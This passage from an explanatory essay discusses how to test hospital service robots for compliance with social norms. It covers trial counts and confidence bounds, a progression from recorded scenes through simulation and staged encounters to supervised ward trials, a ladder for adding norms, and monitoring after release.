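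Robot tests are often much smaller than this. According to *Physical AI* (2026), a robot that succeeds in 20 out of 20 trials could plausibly have a true success rate as low as 83.2%. *LISN* (2025), which tested robots that follow instructions in simulated social settings, used at least three scenarios per task and repeated each scenario five to nine times. Three scenarios repeated nine times make 27 runs, and a robot that succeeded in all 27 could still fail 10% of the time.

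*Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026), which covers robot hands, estimates that measuring a single success rate to within ten percentage points takes about 100 runs on a real robot. It also repeats a warning that many robotics papers may be measuring noise. Comparing two versions of a robot takes more trials. *Physical AI* estimates that telling a 60% success rate from a 70% one takes about 356 trials for each version.

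All these figures assume independent trials. *HolidayFactory 1.0* (2026) points out that each job in a run depends on what earlier jobs left behind, so counting jobs as independent understates the uncertainty. On a ward, the team learns little more from ten passes by the same two nurses on one afternoon than from one pass. If the 300 encounters came from 30 afternoons, and everything within an afternoon went the same way, the team would have only 30 independent observations, and the robot could be breaking the norm 9.5% of the time. The test should therefore cover different shifts, staff and parts of the ward.

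A team that has repaired a known fault can save time by using a test that makes the fault more likely to appear. *Is Parallel Programming Hard* (2017), a programming book, gives the example of a software fault that appears in 1% of runs. It takes 458 clean runs to be 99% sure that a repair has worked, but only 13 if the programmer can devise a test that triggers the fault 30% of the time. If the linen robot tends to overlook people who are signing to each other, the team should stage that encounter instead of waiting for it to happen. This will show whether the repair worked, but not how often the robot fails in an ordinary week.

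Small failure rates also add up across norms. If failures are independent, a robot that keeps each of twenty norms 98% of the time keeps all twenty only 0.98²⁰ ≈ 67% of the time. If they aren't, *Odds Law* (2026) gives a lower limit of 1 − 20 × 0.02 = 60%, when no two failures ever coincide, and an upper limit of 98%, when they always coincide. On a ward they will often coincide, because a dirty camera lens can hide a conversation, a bed and a drawn curtain at once.

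The 67% figure somewhat understates how well the robot would do, since hardly any trip involves all twenty norms. For a trip that involves three, the figure is 94%. But if a hospital wanted all twenty kept 95% of the time, and failures were independent, the robot would have to keep each norm 99.74% of the time. Demonstrating that would take nearly 1,200 encounters per norm without a violation.

### From recordings to the ward

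Teams should not collect the first of those encounters among patients. They usually start with recorded scenes, move to simulation, then stage encounters with volunteers, and only then run a supervised trial where the robot will work.

In *SocialNav-SUB*, Munje, Tang and colleagues (2025) tested vision-language models on 60 scenes, each 2.5 seconds long, that robots had filmed while people steered them through crowds on a university campus. They wrote 4,968 multiple-choice questions about where people were, how they were moving and whether they were interacting with the robot. At least five people answered the questions for each scene, and a model's score was the average share of them who had given the same answer as the model.

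| Source of the answers | Agreement with people |
|---|---|
| The most common human answer | 0.74 |
| Handwritten rules | 0.64 |
| Best model (OpenAI's o4-mini) | 0.62 |
| An average person | 0.60 |

Because people disagreed with one another, the highest possible score was 0.74, which a model would get by always choosing the most common answer. The best model did slightly better than an average person but slightly worse than handwritten rules that used people's positions. These models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may well beat the rules. Still, the result is encouraging for a designer whose robot has to detect only a few facts on one ward, because simple geometry did nearly as well as anything else.

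Recorded scenes are inexpensive, and a team can run the same ones on every new version of the software. But people in a recording can't react to the robot. If the robot being tested would turn left where the recorded one went straight, the team can't find out whether the nurse would have stepped aside. The scoring can also be too generous. Xiao, Song and colleagues (2026), in *E-SocialNav*, graded a small language model partly on how closely its text matched what human annotators had written. "Pass behind the nurses" and "pass between the nurses" could score similarly on that measure. They also graded the action the model chose, which is more useful to a hospital.

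Judging one moment at a time also hides errors that accumulate, as *ABot-N1* (2026) explains. A robot that drifts 2 cm too far left at each of 40 steps ends up 80 cm off its route, perhaps between people who are talking, even though each step looked nearly right. *ABot-N1* therefore tests the robot on whole routes through computer reconstructions of 31 real places, such as shopping malls and road junctions, and scores both whether it arrives and how well it follows social rules.

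A simulator can run thousands of such trips, including dangerous ones in which a child runs out of a doorway. Alyassi and colleagues compared planners in six simulated settings. At doorways, where people and robots have to coordinate, most planners that had learned from experience did better than older, formula-based ones, even though the older ones had the exact map and everyone's position. In corridors, the two kinds did about equally well. The planner that predicted people's movements had the highest success rate overall.

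But the people in these simulations also move by formula, so a simulated nurse never loses her train of thought when a trolley goes past. Alyassi and colleagues point out that some simulated crowds ignore the robot, while others treat it as another person. They also found that only a few navigation programs avoid social groups, so a program's high success rate doesn't show that it won't interrupt a conversation.

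A few real trials can correct an estimate based on many simulated ones, and *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (2025) investigates how to combine the two. Suppose the robot follows a norm on 96% of 5,000 simulated trips. The team repeats 50 of those trips in a real corridor and finds compliance six percentage points lower than in the simulations of those same trips. A better estimate is about 90%, and most of the remaining uncertainty comes from having only 50 real trips.

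In staged encounters, volunteers play the nurses, porters and patients, and the team can repeat an awkward situation as often as needed. *Evaluation of Socially-Aware Robot Navigation*, a 2022 review, found that controlled tests typically use basic situations such as passing, crossing and approaching. A hospital will have to design its own situations, such as two people talking while a bed comes up behind the robot. It can also ask the volunteers to rate each encounter. According to Francis and colleagues, many researchers consider such ratings the best measure of comfort and politeness, but long questionnaires get less reliable answers.

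The choice of volunteers can determine the test result. Francis and colleagues report several cases in which robots avoided hitting their developers but then hit visitors. The developers had probably learned to keep a safe distance without realising it. People who work with robots also tend to be more forgiving of them. The team that built the linen robot, and the staff who taught it, should therefore stay out of the final tests.

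Volunteers know they are in a test, so the last stage is a trial on the ward with a supervisor who can stop the robot. If the robot encounters ten conversations a day, it will take a month to reach 300 encounters. The team should count a violation whenever the supervisor steps in to prevent one. Otherwise, a bad robot with an alert supervisor will have a perfect record. The supervisor should also keep well back, because people may otherwise make way for the supervisor instead of the robot.

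A field trial reveals situations that nobody thought to stage. The team can then stage each one and repeat it with every new version of the robot, as Francis and colleagues recommend. The trial has to last long enough for the novelty to wear off, since people behave differently at their hundredth meeting with a robot than at their tenth. A month is too short to include most emergencies, so the hospital should also include the robot in a fire drill.

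### A ladder for adding norms

A robot that passes these tests has shown that it follows particular norms in a particular place. A designer who wants more from it can proceed in steps and test the robot at each one.

| Step | Test | Evidence from present systems |
|---|---|---|
| 1. One norm in one place | 300 encounters with no violations and no reminders, while deliveries still arrive | The wheelchair Vulcan passed people on the customary side in 88.5% of 61 encounters |
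| 2. The same norm in new places | The same test on wards the designers have never visited | A model of interruptibility went from almost perfect in a kitchen to an F1 score of 0.79 in a new setting |
| 3. Several norms together | Staged scenes in which two or more norms apply, scored jointly | The robot Nao, running SONAR, behaved as intended in 77% of cases |
| 4. Recognising that no known norm fits, and asking | Unfamiliar situations mixed with ordinary ones | CRAFT took 12.4 wrong actions per 100 jobs in unfamiliar simulated scenes, though it could ask questions |
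| 5. Learning a new norm locally | Staff introduce a norm, then test it later without a reminder | Claude Opus 5 succeeded in 55.3% of *NormGym*'s test episodes, against 88% for the best human performances |

Today's robots are somewhere on the first step. They could probably already pass the tests for an easy norm, such as staying silent at night. Norms that depend on recognising what people are doing are further off, and 88.5% is well below 99%. The interruptibility model's score fell, which is a good reason to repeat the tests on each new ward. SONAR's 77% is an average over five tasks, so it doesn't show how often the robot got everything right with the same person.

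The test for asking has to count both missed questions and unnecessary ones, since a robot that asks about everything will never miss an unfamiliar situation. A team might require the robot to ask in at least 45 of 50 unfamiliar situations and in no more than 10 of 200 ordinary ones. An unfamiliar situation could be a row of chairs staff have put out in the corridor for a memorial. Pepper's record with new types of room is promising, but five rooms are too few to conclude much.

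Software agents have made more progress than robots in learning new norms, but mostly in simulation. A robot on a ward would have to learn the new norm without forgetting the old ones or applying the new one too widely, so the test should include the scenes it passed in earlier tests.

The same precaution applies when designers add a norm by hand. A seventh norm makes six new pairs with the existing ones, and the team should stage a test of every pair that can arise in practice. The norm-learning game that Malle and colleagues propose is a good place to start. The robot can then spend two weeks recording what it would have done under the new norm, without acting on it. Staff can read the record and catch the worst mistakes before they affect anyone.

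### After release

Alyassi and colleagues describe learning from feedback after release as an open problem, so for now a hospital will have to rely mainly on people to notice when a robot's behaviour becomes a nuisance.

Complaining has to be quick, because a nurse won't fill in a two-page form about a trolley. She might press a button on it or ring the number on its side. The time and place are enough for the team to find the encounter in the robot's log, which should record what the robot detected, which norms it applied, which route it chose and which software version it was running. The team can then work out whether the robot failed to detect a conversation or detected it and went through anyway.

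Complaints alone will understate the problem, since most people who have to step round a robot carry on with their work. The robot's log has a worse gap, because the robot can't record a conversation it failed to detect. Somebody should watch the robot at random times, in person or on video, until they have seen, say, 50 encounters a month. If they see no violations, the true rate could still be as high as about 6% after one month, but only about 1% after six. The count should restart after any software update that changes the robot's behaviour. On a ward, the hospital should store people's outlines instead of their faces where it can, and delete the recordings after a few weeks unless somebody has complained.

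It also helps to decide in advance what result would take the robot out of service. If the true violation rate were 1%, a monthly sample of 50 would contain three or more violations only about 1.4% of the time, so three would be a good reason to withdraw the robot from that corridor until somebody finds the cause.

Sometimes the robot works perfectly but the norm is out of date. Malle and colleagues' method includes continuous updating of the norms after release, but somebody still has to notice when a norm should be withdrawn. A typical sign is that staff keep waving the robot through while it waits for them. A lack of complaints is a less reliable sign. If nobody has complained about noise at night for a year, the robot may simply have been quiet. Before withdrawing a norm, the ward manager should look up the reason for it and ask the people it was meant to protect.

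The manager can then suspend the norm on that ward only. The team can rerun the staged scenes, because other norms may have depended on the suspended one. Without a rule to keep right, a detour round two nurses might take the robot into the path of oncoming beds. If the robot also uses a general language model, deleting the norm may not be enough, because the model may still follow the custom from its training. The team should replace the old norm with an explicit permission, such as "you may pass people who have stepped aside", and check that the robot uses it.

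### Whether the ladder leads to general competence

A sceptic could object that no robot will ever learn the full range of human norms this way. At one new norm a month, a robot would need almost 800 years to learn the 9,500 norms that a person might use, and no hospital could stage a test for every pair of norms. Researchers have no general test to use instead. *Toward understanding the effects of socially aware robot behavior* notes that earlier experiments on norm-following robots covered only specific scenarios, and it reports a survey of researchers on what a general test would need.

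The objection is right that adding norms by hand won't produce a robot that can go anywhere, though it is a good way to build a dependable trolley. The objection is weaker against a robot that can recognise an unfamiliar situation, ask about it and learn from the answer, because its designers no longer have to supply every norm. A robot also doesn't have to go through the steps in order. A much better general model might pass the later tests without anyone teaching it norms one by one.

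A team can test this ability by sampling norms instead of encounters. Suppose it collects 30 customs at random from wards the robot has never visited, and the robot learns 28 of them well enough to pass. The team can be 95% confident that the robot would learn at least about 80% of the customs on such wards, including untested ones. Claude Opus 5's score in *NormGym* suggests that current systems would do much worse than 28 out of 30, but a hospital could afford to run the test.

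The sceptic can fairly reply that testing a robot on a sample of ward customs doesn't show how it would behave in a school or at a funeral. Hospitals trust a new porter after an interview and a week of supervision because they have long experience of how people who behave well in one place behave in another. They have no such experience with robots, and the next software version may behave differently from the last. Evidence of general competence would have to come from many kinds of place, and even a generally competent robot would fail to learn some norms. For norms that protect people from serious harm, such as keeping the way clear for a patient on a bed, an 80% chance of learning isn't good enough, so a hospital should keep testing each of them separately.
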